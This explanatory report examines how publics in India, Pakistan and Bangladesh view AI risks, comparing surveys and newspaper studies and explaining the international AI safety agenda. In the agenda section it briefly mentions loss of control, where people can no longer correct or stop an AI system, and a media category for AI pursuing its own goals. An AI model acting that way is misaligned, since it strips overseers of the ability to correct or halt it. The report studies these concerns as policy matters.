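# How South Asian publics see the risks of AI, and what this means for AI governance

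## The publics, the countries and the international AI safety agenda

Public opinion on artificial intelligence (AI) in South Asia covers what people have heard of the technology, which harms they expect from it and whom they would trust to control it. India, Pakistan and Bangladesh together have about 1.9 billion people, nearly a quarter of the world's population. Their governments are writing AI policy while other governments, companies and researchers, most of them in richer countries, work out how to prevent severe harm from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. This work may not address anything people in South Asia worry about, and their governments may not adopt its results. There is much more evidence for India than for Pakistan or Bangladesh.

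### The three publics

India had 1.47 billion people at the end of 2025, Pakistan 256.2 million and Bangladesh 176.2 million, according to the UN-based count in DataReportal's *Digital 2026*. India makes up more than three quarters of the three countries' combined population, so a population-weighted average for "South Asia" mostly reflects India.

At India's last completed census, in 2011, about 80% of people were Hindu and 14% Muslim, with smaller Christian and Sikh minorities. Muslims were about 96% of the population in Pakistan's 2023 census and 91% in Bangladesh's 2022 census, where another 8% were Hindu. If the 2011 share still holds, India now has over 200 million Muslims, more than the entire population of Bangladesh. Nearly all Bangladeshis speak Bengali. Hindi, India's largest language, was the mother tongue of about 44% of Indians in 2011, and the constitution lists 21 other languages.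 Urdu is Pakistan's national language but the first language of only about 9% of its people. Punjabi is the most common first language there, at 37%. The central governments of India and Pakistan use English, and most writing on AI safety is in English, but only about one in ten Indians reported speaking any English in 2011.

The statistical offices of India, Pakistan and Bangladesh have each recently run a large household survey of internet use. India's covered 34,950 households in early 2025, according to MoSPI's *Results of Comprehensive Modular Survey* (2025), a press note from the statistics ministry. The People's Archive of Rural India's *Comprehensive Modular Survey* summary gives the national totals. Pakistan's survey, the Pakistan Bureau of Statistics' *Household Integrated Economic Survey (HIES) 2024-25*, covered about 32,800 households. Bangladesh's covered about 264,000, according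 to *Bangladesh achieves near-universal digital connectivity* (2026) by BSS, the state news agency. GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, asks the same questions in many countries but surveys far fewer people, about 1,000 adults in most countries and 2,000 in India. *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2025* (2025) gives its 2024 results.

| | India | Pakistan | Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet users, national survey | 70% (age 15+) | 57% (age 10+) | 53.4% |
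| Internet users, men / women | 76.7% / 63.1% | 57% / 57% | 56.6% / 50.2% |
| Own a mobile phone, men / women | 83.9% / 56.2% | 69% / 31% | 70.0% / 58.9% |
| Own a smartphone, men / women, adults in GSMA's 2024 survey | 58% / 36% | 58% / 30% | 40% / 25% |

GSMA measures the gender gap in mobile internet use as the men's share minus the women's share, divided by the men's share. In Pakistan in 2024, 60% of men and 45% of women used mobile internet, a gap of 25%. The gap was 33% in India and 39% in Bangladesh. Pakistan's gap fell to 8% in 2025, according to GSMA's next survey, which Hussain (2026) reported in *Pakistan's mobile internet gender gap falls to 8%*. For South Asia as a whole, GSMA's *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2026* (2026) reports a gap of 25%, down from 32% a year earlier, with 330 million women still not using mobile internet.

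Some people use mobile internet without owning a phone that can connect to it, above all in Pakistan. Hussain reports that among mobile internet users there, 28% of women and 4% of men have no internet-enabled phone of their own. Only 48% of the women without one go online every day, compared with 94% of the women who have one. A woman who borrows her husband's phone for an hour counts as an internet user, but she has little chance to try out a chatbot alone.

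The surveys differ, sometimes widely, on how many people are online. GSMA found that 39% of Indian women used mobile internet in late 2024 and that 38% did not know it existed. A few months later the Indian ministry found that 63.1% of women used the internet. Its sample was slightly younger, but not by enough to explain the difference. The National Family Health Survey supports the higher figure. According to NDTV, it found in 2023–24 that 64.3% of Indian women had used the internet, up from 33.3% in 2019–21, although it interviews only women under 50 and counts anyone who has ever been online. In Bangladesh, a separate quarterly survey found 48.9% of people online in September 2025, according to The Financial Express, but it included children from the age of five. The official surveys have much larger samples, so they are probably the better guide to how many people are online, while GSMA's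 is probably better for comparing countries.

Location, age and wealth affect digital access as much as sex does. In Bangladesh, 75.7% of people in towns and 43.6% in the countryside use the internet, according to The Financial Express' *Deep digital divide persists across Bangladesh* (2026); in Pakistan, the figures are 69% and 49%. Among Indians aged 15 to 24, the divide has almost gone, with 94.3% online, but the divide in smartphone ownership is still wide. According to MoSPI, 48.4% of women in rural India own a mobile phone and about three quarters of these owners have a smartphone, so roughly 37% of rural women own a smartphone, compared with about 80% of urban men. *IHDS Research Digest July 2026* (2026), from the Indian economic research institute NCAER, found that women in the poorest households were furthest behind, and that there was a persistent gap between the sexes among the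 better-off too.

Most people in all three countries work informally. Our World in Data (2025), using data from the International Labour Organization (ILO), describes such work as having no formal arrangements in law or in practice, and often no basic social or legal protection. Pathak's *Informal Employment in India remains close to 90 per cent since 2014* gives the ILO's shares as 88.8% in India, 84.9% in Bangladesh and 84.3% in Pakistan. Sri Lanka's share is lower, at 67%, and PEI's *Revisiting Informality in South Asia* (2024) reports a similar pattern. The figures vary somewhat with the definition used. In Pakistan's own labour survey, 80.8% of workers were informal, or 72.1% outside agriculture on an older and narrower definition, according to Geo News' *How many Pakistanis perform informal work?*. On any of these counts, the typical worker who loses a livelihood to a machine has no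 notice period or severance pay.

### Risk perception, frame and salience

People can see different risks in the same software. Suppose a chatbot speaks fluent Bengali and runs on a cheap phone. A young man who answers customer calls for a bank in Dhaka worries about his salary. His mother, whom a caller once tricked into reading out a bank code, worries that another caller could have the chatbot pose as a bank officer all day. The imam of the neighbourhood mosque has noticed that people now ask the phone whether an injection breaks a fast, and that fewer of them come to him.

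Risk perception is what people believe could go wrong with a technology, how likely they think it is and how much it worries them. People do not always worry most about the harms they think are most likely. For example, a young man may be nearly certain that swindlers will use chatbots but not worry about it, because he trusts himself to hang up. He may also think every evening about losing his job, even though he considers that only possible.

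A frame is the kind of problem people take a danger to be. For the young man the chatbot is a jobs problem, for his mother a crime problem and for the imam a religious one. Frames matter to governments because each suggests a different remedy from a different office. A jobs problem goes to the labour ministry and a crime problem to the police, the banks and the telecom regulator, while a religious problem may go to scholars or, in a harsher version, to the courts. None of these frames leads on its own to the question of whether engineers could still switch off a far more capable successor to the chatbot.

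People also think about AI in terms of technologies they already know. Hussain reports that among mobile internet users in Pakistan, 38% of women and 32% of men named scams or fraud as something that keeps them from using it more. These users already see crime as a risk of using their phones, whether or not AI is involved.

Salience is how readily a worry comes to mind without prompting. If you ask the mother what bothers her about the chatbot, she will talk about fraud. If you ask her whether chatbots might also weaken the authority of religious scholars, she may well say yes, even if she had never thought about it before. She may be sincere, but her agreement with a suggestion gives no reason to think she would raise the matter herself, let alone vote on it.

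### The international AI safety agenda

The international AI safety agenda consists of the summits, reports, institutes and proposed agreements through which governments, researchers and companies try to prevent severe harm from frontier AI. It took shape in November 2023, when the British government held a summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". India, the United States and China were among the signatories, but Pakistan and Bangladesh did not take part. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set limits on the severe risks they would tolerate and to hold back any model they could not keep within those limits. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the French hosts gave more attention to investment and the public benefits of AI. New Delhi hosted the summit in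 February 2026.

Two longer-lasting institutions came out of Bletchley. The *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the scientific evidence and makes no policy recommendations. Around a hundred experts contribute to it, and full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. Government safety institutes, the first of which were Britain's and America's, employ technical staff to test models for dangerous abilities, often before release. Britain and America have since dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. Ten founding members, none of them from South Asia, set up an international network of these institutes in November 2024.

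The agenda chiefly aims to prevent three harms: help for people trying to make biological or chemical weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Some researchers think that loss of control could end in human extinction. Bengio and his co-authors also treat scams, deepfakes (realistic audio, images or video of a person, made or altered with AI) and disruption of the labour market as risks of general-purpose AI. Their report therefore covers the worries of the Dhaka bank clerk and his mother, but the promises that companies made in Seoul cover them much less.

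In 2026 the debate turned to how fast AI should be developed. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law that would require the leading laboratories to assess risks, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the firms would be writing rules to suit themselves. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants an agreement that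 humans must always keep control of AI, and his office has said that Britain will pursue it through its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. India is a member of the G20, but Pakistan and Bangladesh are not.

### Uptake and legitimacy

Uptake is the adoption of a part of this agenda in a country's policy, law, institutions or public debate. Anyone can check for it by looking for a statute, an institute or a treaty signature. Legitimacy is a rule-maker's justified claim to be accepted by those whom its rules affect, which official records can't establish. If a government signed a treaty on frontier AI that its citizens had never heard of, and that made the chatbots they rely on more expensive or slower to improve, there would be uptake with a weak claim to legitimacy. There could also be legitimacy without uptake, if people would gladly accept international limits but their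 government rejected them for reasons of industrial policy.

Public opinion influences uptake of the international AI safety agenda by putting pressure on governments. Ministers respond to worries that fill newspapers, bring petitioners to their offices or lose them votes, so a danger that people acknowledge only when an interviewer mentions it gives a minister little reason to act. Officials can also act without public demand, for example by setting up a safety institute because a foreign partner proposed it or because they want a seat at a summit.

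Public opinion is one kind of evidence about whether a rule is legitimate. If people accept a rule knowing what they would give up and what it would protect them from, its makers have a stronger claim to legitimacy, even if the danger ranked low among those people's concerns. But approval in a poll does not establish legitimacy by itself. Respondents may be misinformed, or other countries may have written the rule without giving them a say, and either would weaken the makers' claim however high the approval. Opposition needs equally careful interpretation, since people may reject a sound rule because of a rumour about it.

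Legitimacy and the pressure for uptake also differ in whose opinions count. According to official surveys, about three in ten Indians over 15 are offline, as are more than four in ten people in Pakistan and Bangladesh. These offline people add little to the pressure for uptake because they don't post or answer online polls. But a rule-maker who claims legitimacy should still explain its decisions to them, because an engineered epidemic would also reach villages without a phone signal.

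## How surveys measure opinion on AI in South Asia

In 2026 two large surveys produced nearly opposite results on how well Indians know AI. The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington, found that 39% of Indian adults had heard or read nothing about AI and 13% had heard a lot. Ipsos, a market research company based in Paris, found that 82% of Indians said they had a good understanding of what AI is. The results differ mainly because the two organisations reached different people, and partly because they asked different questions.

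### Who the surveys reach

Pew's spring 2026 survey is nationally representative, so its sample represents all adults in a country, including those offline. Pew surveyed 42,151 adults in 36 countries, according to Business Standard's *India less worried about AI job losses than other countries* (2026), which also gives the Indian results. Pew added the United States from a separate survey in June. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports growing awareness of AI across the 37 countries and growing concern in some of them.

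Pew Research Center's *India and Pakistan* states in its methodology that interviewers in South Asia spoke to people face to face, so they could include people without phones. The sample sizes below come from Pew's *How do South Asians view other countries in the region?*, which draws on the same survey. The margins of error are for a simple random sample and a result near 50%. The true margins are somewhat larger, because interviewers usually visit clusters of neighbouring households.

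| | Adults interviewed, 8 February to 7 May 2026 | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| India | 3,566 | ±1.6 points |
| Sri Lanka | 2,513 | ±2.0 points |
| Bangladesh | 1,044 | ±3.0 points |
| Pakistan | 1,039 | ±3.0 points |

These samples are large enough for national figures, but the smaller two are too small to measure minority opinion precisely. About 80 of the 1,044 Bangladeshis would be Hindus, and a result for them alone could be off by 11 percentage points either way. Pew's 2025 survey on AI included only India among the four countries, so there is no trend data for the other three.

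For its *AI Monitor 2026*, published in June, Ipsos (2026) surveyed 32 countries using an online panel, a pool of internet users who answer surveys. In South Asia, members of such panels are more urban, educated and affluent than the general population. They are also likely to know more about AI. In its 2025 survey, Pew Research Center found that young adults, men, people with more education and people who are online almost constantly were the most likely to have heard a lot about AI.

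Pew's results show that the Ipsos figure of 82% is far too high for India as a whole. Only 42% of Indian adults told Pew that they had heard even a little about AI. Even if all of them claimed a good understanding of it, the national figure would be about half the Ipsos one. The Ipsos panel is also not typical of Indian internet users. About 70% of Indians over 15 are online, according to the statistics ministry. If nobody offline had heard of AI, 60% of internet users (42 out of every 70) would have heard of it. The real share is probably a little lower, because some people offline will have heard of AI from television or from their children.

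Workplace surveys have the same problem. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), cites a University of Melbourne online survey in which over 80% of Indian employees said they regularly used AI at work, compared with an average of 58% across 47 countries. The report warns that such surveys can over-represent young, urban and educated people in emerging economies, and notes that AI use rises with national income in data on whole populations. Nearly nine in ten Indian workers are in informal jobs, and few street vendors or farm labourers will have answered an online survey about AI at work.

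The Ipsos panel may still be a better guide than Pew's sample to the pressure on ministers, because its members resemble the people who post about AI, write to newspapers and work in offices that are starting to use it. Pew's sample is much better for judging what Indians as a whole would accept.

### What people take "AI" to mean

Awareness is the share of people who say they have heard or read about AI. In Pew's 2026 survey, 13% of Indians had heard a lot, 29% a little and 39% nothing, and the other 19% gave no answer. The medians across the 37 countries were 31%, 42% and 21%. The share of Indians who had heard a lot was about the same in 2025, at 14%, according to Futurism's *Désabusé et Méfiant*. Of the 25 countries in that year's survey, only Kenya, at 12%, is known to have had a lower share.

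But people can be familiar with AI without recognising the name. Gallup, the American polling company, encountered this while preparing AI questions for its World Poll, which covers more than 140 countries. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, by Lau and Nugroho, describes 48 cognitive interviews that Gallup held in late 2025 with users and non-users of AI in India, Colombia, Britain and South Africa. In a cognitive interview, the researcher asks a draft question and then asks how the participant understood it and arrived at an answer.

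When the interviewers asked what AI meant, most participants talked about chatbots. They often left out search tools, smart home devices and the systems businesses use to make predictions. Some South Africans called all AI "ChatGPT". Gallup tried defining AI abstractly, as something that lets computers do things that usually need human thinking, but found that this confused people more than it helped. The final version describes common uses, such as writing text, making images and answering questions, and names tools that people in each country are likely to know.

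Translation probably makes the problem worse in South Asia. The formal terms for artificial intelligence, *kritrim buddhimatta* in Hindi and Bengali and *masnoi zahanat* in Urdu, sound bookish to many speakers. A shopkeeper in Lucknow who uses the assistant in WhatsApp to write messages to his suppliers may tell an interviewer that he has heard nothing about *kritrim buddhimatta*, even though he would have recognized "AI" or the name of the app. Pew's 39% may therefore somewhat overstate how many Indians have never come across the technology, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap with Ipsos.

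The words used for feelings can also affect survey results. Ipsos asks whether people are "nervous" and Pew whether they are "concerned". In Hindi, *chinta* covers both concern and worry, and a translator who picks a stronger or weaker word can change the result even when opinions have stayed the same.

### Concern, nervousness and excitement

Pew, Ipsos and Gallup all ask how people feel about AI in general, but they let people answer in different ways.

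| | Pew | Ipsos | Gallup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does more AI in daily life make you more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both? | Do you agree that products and services using AI make you nervous? Do they make you excited? | Do you feel each of several emotions about AI, yes or no? |
| How someone with mixed feelings answers | "Equally" | Agrees with both statements | Says yes to both kinds of emotion |
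| People who have never heard of AI | Can answer or say they are unsure | Mostly absent from the Indian panel | Skip the questions |

eWeek's *Americans Most Worried About AI's Global Impact* reports that 19% of Indians in Pew's 2025 survey were more concerned than excited about AI. It reports a lower share only for South Korea, at 16%. Across the countries surveyed, Pew found that a median of 16% were mainly excited, with no country above 30%. In 2026, a median of 37% were mainly concerned and 41% were equally concerned and excited, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026).

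In Bangladesh, people excited about AI outnumber those concerned about it in 2026, which is true of few other countries, according to a Russian news item, АПН's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026). But only 10% of Bangladeshis are excited, and the concerned must be fewer still, so more than 80% either felt both equally or gave no answer. Too few people leaned either way to call this public optimistic.

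In 2026, 63% of Ipsos's Indian respondents said AI products made them nervous, while a year earlier 19% of Indians told Pew they were mainly concerned. The form of the question seems to account for much of this apparent conflict. Ipsos asked about excitement and nervousness separately, and 79% of its Indian respondents said AI products made them excited. At least 42% must therefore have agreed with both statements, so at most 21% were nervous without being excited. That is close to Pew's 19%, though the match may be partly luck because the samples and years differ.

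Gallup first planned to ask, "does AI make you feel more hopeful or more worried?" Lau and Nugroho explain that participants in the cognitive interviews found the question engaging but would not keep to the two options. An Indian woman said she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". Another Indian participant thought AI might improve but said that for now it could "be dangerous and even ruin lives". A British participant was calm about his own prospects but worried about people early in their careers. A South African man was proud of ChatGPT, which he called his firm's fifteenth employee, but in the same interview feared that it might kill people because it knows their weaknesses. Gallup dropped the question and now asks about each emotion separately.

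The interviews are good evidence that mixed feelings about AI are real and that agreeing with two opposite statements is not necessarily a mistake. But they covered 48 people in four countries, so they can't show how common such feelings are in India. Gallup also found that many people who knew of AI but didn't use it gave reasoned answers. One Indian non-user explained that AI tools improve as they receive more training data. Gallup is still checking how well this group understands the questions in the full poll.

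In September 2026 Gallup and its partner Microsoft published survey results for 37 countries. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of them. On average, 57% of people had never used AI, according to *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (ABC Color, 2026). *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) adds that worry was high in Western countries. Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West", which *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes as a pattern in which people in wealthy countries with many daily users tend to fear more for the future. None of these figures is specific to India, Pakistan or Bangladesh, and an average over 37 countries can't show what people in any one country think. People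 who have never heard of AI skip the questions on feelings, so a Gallup figure for a country like India would also leave out a large part of the population.

The order of questions and answers affects all three polls. In the American version of its question, Pew Research Center (2026) shows "excited" first to some respondents and "concerned" first to others, because people reading a list on a screen tend to pick an early option. "Equally" always comes last. People who listen to an interviewer tend to favour the last option they heard, so if interviewers in South Asia read the list in the same order, the "equally" group may be a few points too large. Earlier questions also affect answers. Someone who has just answered a question about AI taking jobs will probably sound more worried about AI in general than someone who has just described using it for homework.

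### Answers influenced by advertisers

In Ipsos's 2026 survey, 54% of Indians said they would trust AI answers more if advertisers had influenced those answers, compared with an average of 19% across the countries surveyed. It is hard to think of a good reason why advertisers' influence would increase trust, so this result should make readers careful with the survey's other Indian figures.

One possible explanation is acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, or the related habit of choosing the most favourable answer. Survey researchers find this more often in some countries than in others. It would raise India's figures for excitement, nervousness and understanding of AI, which are all high.

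Ipsos's earlier results count against a simple version of this explanation, in which Indian respondents agree with every statement. In 2025, 67% of Indians agreed that companies should disclose when a product uses AI, compared with 79% across all the countries, according to Apeejay News. However, the 2025 Indian sample was different and mostly not online, so the 2026 panel could still have a strong tendency to agree.

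Many Indians may view advertising favourably. In the 2025 survey, 44% of Indian respondents said they trusted AI-made advertising images and 44% trusted AI-written product descriptions, compared with 30% across all countries for each. But these 14-point gaps are much smaller than the 35-point gap for answers influenced by advertisers, so favourable views of advertising probably explain only part of that gap. Some respondents may also have misread "influenced by advertisers" to mean that a known brand stands behind the answer, which is a reason for trust in a market full of counterfeits. Others may have clicked through without reading the questions, as some members of any paid panel do.

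The most likely explanation is a mixture of misreading, a habit of giving favourable answers, and some real goodwill. Ipsos could test this cheaply by asking half of the panel whether they would trust such answers more, and the other half whether they would trust them less. If majorities said yes to both, the item would be measuring the habit. Until then, a high level of agreement in the Indian panel is weak evidence by itself. Comparisons between items are safer, because a general habit of agreeing raises agreement with all of them. For example, the finding that more Indians on the panel are excited than nervous is better supported than the finding that 79% are excited.

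Gallup's new format has this problem too. Its separate yes-or-no questions let people express mixed feelings, but also let them say yes to everything. A forced choice prevents that but leaves no room for mixed feelings. Pew's question, which includes the option "equally", is a reasonable compromise, although people who have no opinion and would rather not say so also choose that option.

### Did nervousness rise in India?

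The *AI Index Report 2026*, using Ipsos data, says that nervousness about AI rose more in India than in any other country surveyed, by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, while excitement rose by only 2. In 2025, 66% of Indians were nervous and 65% excited, which Ipsos (2025) summed up as being excited and nervous "in equal measure". These figures imply that about 52% were nervous and 63% excited in 2024.

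Ipsos's 2026 tables show no earlier figures for India, probably because Ipsos changed its method there. In 2025 it surveyed India on a separate platform, IndiaBus, and the other 29 countries on its online platform, according to the technical note that Agency Reporter reproduces. In 2026 it used an online panel for India. The Indian sample for the 2025 AI survey was probably similar to the one that Autocar Pro's *India Maintains Second-Highest Consumer Sentiment Score Globally in July 2025* (2025) describes for another Ipsos survey that year. That sample had about 2,200 people, of whom 1,800 answered face to face and 400 online, all from the three higher social classes in cities and towns.

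Among Indian respondents, excitement about AI rose from 65% to 79% in a year, while nervousness fell from 66% to 63%. Some of this may be a real change of opinion. But the sample also changed, and because online panels attract people who like technology, that alone could produce the same jump in excitement. Nobody can separate the two effects from these figures.

The rise from 2024 to 2025 came before the switch. If Ipsos used IndiaBus in both years, the results are comparable, and chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than three or four points between two samples of about 2,200 people. A greater tendency to agree with any statement is also a poor explanation, because it should have raised excitement by a similar amount. The rise among the people sampled is therefore probably real.

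Ipsos's Indian sample left out the villages, where about two thirds of Indians live, and the poorer classes in the towns, so its results don't represent India as a whole. The AI Index doesn't mention this limit, though it adds a similar warning to the workplace survey. Pew has no comparable national figure for 2024. In 2025 it found that about one in five Indians were mainly concerned about AI, which is consistent with nervousness growing among better-off townspeople while many others had barely heard of the technology.

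### Don't-know answers

The don't-know rate, the share of respondents who say they are unsure or give no answer, is far higher in India than in rich countries. This can make two publics look more different than they are. An example is Pew Research Center's question on whether AI will lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference over the next 20 years. The American figures are from Pew's June 2026 survey.

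| | Fewer jobs | More jobs | Little difference | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 29% | 21% | 12% | 35% |
| United States | 71% | 5% | 10% | 14% |

Read directly, Americans are more than twice as likely as Indians to expect fewer jobs, and the gap is 42 points. To take out the effect of the don't-knows, divide the share expecting fewer jobs by the share who gave any view:

- India: 29 ÷ (29 + 21 + 12) = 29 ÷ 62 = 47%
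- United States: 71 ÷ (71 + 5 + 10) = 71 ÷ 86 = 83%

The 29% figure understates how pessimistic Indians are about jobs, because nearly half of those with a view expect fewer jobs. Excluding don't-know answers only narrows the gap between the two countries from 42 points to 36, so most of the gap comes from differences in what people with a view expect.

The calculation assumes that unsure people would split the same way as everyone else if they made up their minds. There is no evidence for this, and it may well be wrong. Pew found that people who know less about AI are generally more likely to be unsure, and that in around half of the countries people who know more are more likely to expect job losses. The 47% will be too low if unsure Indians grow more pessimistic as they learn about AI, but it may be too high if they are mostly farmers and labourers who see no way for a chatbot to do their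 work.

Americans in these samples are more pessimistic about jobs than Indians, regardless of how the unsure respondents would answer. Even if every Indian who was unsure or gave no answer expected fewer jobs, the Indian share would be 67%, below the 71% of Americans who said they expected fewer jobs.

The sum doesn't correct for other differences between the two surveys. Americans answered online and Indians face to face. People find it easier to pick "not sure" on a screen than to admit it to a stranger, though they sometimes find it harder to give an opinion when relatives are listening. More importantly, people can have a view on AI without knowing about it. In India, 62% of adults gave a view on jobs, but only 42% said they had heard even a little about AI. At least 20% of adults, or about a third of those with a view, therefore predicted the effects of a technology they had not said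 they had heard of. Some, like the shopkeeper in Lucknow, will have known it by another name. Others probably guessed from the interviewer's words, or reasoned that machines have replaced workers before. Answering this way is sensible, but the opinion may change as soon as the person learns more.

"Don't know" answers also complicate comparisons within a country. In India, 33% of adults under 35 expect fewer jobs, compared with 20% of those aged 50 and over. Older Indians may be more hopeful, but they may also be unsure more often, in which case the age gap would shrink or vanish among people with a view.

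Changes in how many people decline to answer can also distort trends. In Bangladesh, the share of people with a favourable view of Pakistan rose from 40% in 2024 to 54% in 2026, while the share who gave no answer fell by 17 points. The whole rise could have come from people who had declined to answer in 2024, perhaps because people speak more freely since the government fell in August that year. The same could happen with opinion on AI. As more Indians hear about AI, some of the 35% who are unsure how it will affect jobs will form a view, and the share expecting fewer jobs will probably rise even if nobody changes an existing opinion.

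## What people post and newspapers print about AI

Studies of posts and newspaper articles record what people write about AI without being asked by an interviewer, so they come closer than surveys to measuring salience, though only among editors and people who post. The best of these studies cover English-language newspapers in India up to autumn 2024. For Pakistan, the main source is a set of 37 opinion columns. There is much less research on social media, especially in Hindi, Urdu and Bangla, and Indian newspapers can't be used to infer what Pakistanis or Bangladeshis write.

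### How articles become percentages

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) counts the AI risks that online news outlets in India and five other countries reported between January 2022 and October 2024. Its method has six steps, and a study of social media posts would follow much the same ones.

1. They drew up 40 search terms, such as "chatbot", "deepfake" and "facial recognition", and ran them through GDELT, a database of online news. This produced 921,057 links.
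2. They dropped news aggregators and press-release sites, which left 178,172 links. They could download only 31,252 of these articles, because the rest had disappeared or were behind a paywall or sign-up page.
3. They used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to pick out the articles that described an effect of AI. It selected 20,935.
4. They had the model summarise each harmful effect in a sentence. It found 36,793 harms in 12,385 articles.
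5. They had it assign each harm to one of seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier lists of AI risks, or to "other".
6. For each country, they divided the number of articles with a harm in a given category by the number of articles with any harm. In India, 434 of 1,255 articles reported malicious use of AI, which makes 34.6%.

To check the fifth step, the researchers sorted 300 harms by hand and compared the results with the model's. The average F1 score was 0.90, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines precision (the share of texts put in a category that belong there) with recall (the share of texts belonging there that the model found):

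F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The scores ranged from 0.76 for over-reliance on AI and loss of human autonomy to 1.00 for failures of AI systems. Classification errors at the lower end of that range can noticeably distort a category's percentage. Suppose 100 of 1,000 harms belong in a category, and a model finds 90 of them but wrongly adds 45 of the other 900. Precision is 67%, recall is 90% and F1 is 0.77, but the category's measured share is 13.5% instead of 10%. This error affects rare categories most, because more harms fall outside them and can be wrongly added.

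Only 9% of the harms came from Indian articles, so a random sample of 300 would include about 26 from India. The score of 0.90 is therefore weak evidence of how well the model sorted Indian news.

### Indian newspapers

The 1,255 Indian articles came from four outlets, with three quarters from The Times of India and NDTV. An article can report several kinds of harm, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

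| Category | Includes | India | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fraud, disinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks, weapons | 34.6% | 31.1% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | Job losses, inequality, concentrated power, weak regulation, energy use | 28.9% | 37.4% |
| Misinformation | False information spread unintentionally | 16.4% | 19.5% |
| Privacy and security | Leaked personal data, hacked AI systems | 15.9% | 14.4% |
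| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair treatment of groups, abusive content | 15.5% | 20.2% |
| AI system safety and failures | Unreliable systems, dangerous abilities, AI pursuing its own goals | 14.8% | 20.1% |
| Human-computer interaction | Over-reliance, loss of autonomy | 8.2% | 9.2% |

Malicious use ranked first among the harms in Indian coverage, but the search terms may have raised its rank. Allaham and colleagues took the terms from The New York Times and a database of AI failures. The list includes "deepfake" and "weapons system", which bring in stories of misuse, but no term specific to job losses. Comparisons between countries are more reliable because the researchers used the same terms everywhere. Indian outlets wrote about socioeconomic and environmental harms less often than American outlets did, partly because Indian articles described fewer harms each, an average of 2.6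 compared with 3.0.

These figures leave out articles that reported no harm, so they can't show whether Indian coverage was favourable overall. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) measured tone in 8,924 articles about AI from North America, China, India and the Middle East. The 3,167 Indian articles appeared in The Times of India, Hindustan Times and The Hindu between January 2022 and early September 2024. Because a search for "AI" also returns articles about Air India, the researchers had GPT-4o name three central topics for each article and kept only the articles that had AI among the three. This filter had a weighted F1 of 0.85 on 100 hand-labelled articles.

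Two AI models, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini, then rated how each article presented AI and summed up its moral in a sentence and a few keywords. The published regression coefficients imply that about 58% of the Indian articles were positive about AI, 28% neutral and 14% negative, compared with about 25%, 42% and 33% of the North American articles. Roughly 42% of the Indian articles and 58% of the North American ones had a cautionary moral, with keywords such as "risk", "privacy" or "responsibility".

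The difference between the regions is more reliable than the cautionary share for each region. For the same Indian articles, the coefficients imply a cautionary share of about 51% with Gemini and 33% with GPT-4o. Human raters found most keywords from both models at least moderately relevant, so the models probably picked out different parts of the same articles. The list of cautionary keywords also includes "trust" and "transparency", which could come from an article praising a company's AI.

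Piper and Pearman attribute much of the gap to a habit of negative reporting in North America. When they adjusted for tone, the difference in cautionary morals shrank from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0. But they measured tone with a prompt about how the story presented AI, and an article that warns about AI will usually present it negatively. Adjusting for tone therefore removes part of the difference they set out to explain. It remains unclear whether Indian newspapers were hopeful about AI in particular or are hopeful about most things.

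*Mapping the sociotechnical imaginaries of generative AI*, a comparison of newspapers in four countries, found a similar pattern. British and American newspapers wrote more about displaced workers and misinformation, while Indian and Chinese newspapers wrote more about technological leadership, economic growth and social progress. Two of these studies rely heavily on the Times of India, which supplied 56% of Piper and Pearman's Indian articles and 47% of those in the count of risks, so the studies confirm each other less strongly than three separate samples of Indian opinion would. Most Indians don't speak English, and Hindi or Tamil newspapers may cover AI differently.

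### Pakistani opinion columns

*Representations of Artificial Intelligence in Pakistani Newspapers* (Abbas and Ashfaq, 2025) covers the 37 opinion columns on AI published in three English-language dailies, Dawn, Pakistan Today and The Nation, from January 2023 to January 2024. Eleven (30%) were about the risks and rewards of AI in general, six (16%) about education, five (14%) about law and order, four (11%) about the military and intelligence, and three (8%) about politics. Healthcare and business had one column each, and the other six covered various subjects.

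The researchers judged each column's tone by keywords, counting helping lawyers or creating jobs as positive and brain drain, job losses or cyberwarfare as negative. A column was neutral if positive and negative keywords balanced or if it called for unbiased and accurate use of AI. Twelve columns were positive, nine negative and sixteen neutral. Four of the five columns on law and order were positive, and their main hope was that AI would speed up the courts. Six of the eleven columns on risks and rewards were negative.

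Abbas and Ashfaq call this a pilot study, and they don't report checking whether a second person would have sorted the columns the same way. Their result for business suggests that they needed to. They count the only column on business as negative, although their description of it is mostly about firms using AI to detect fraud and deal with customers, with few owners worried. The sample is so small that reclassifying one column moves a share by almost three percentage points. The percentages therefore mean little, but the study is useful as a list of what educated Pakistani columnists wrote about in the year after ChatGPT came out.

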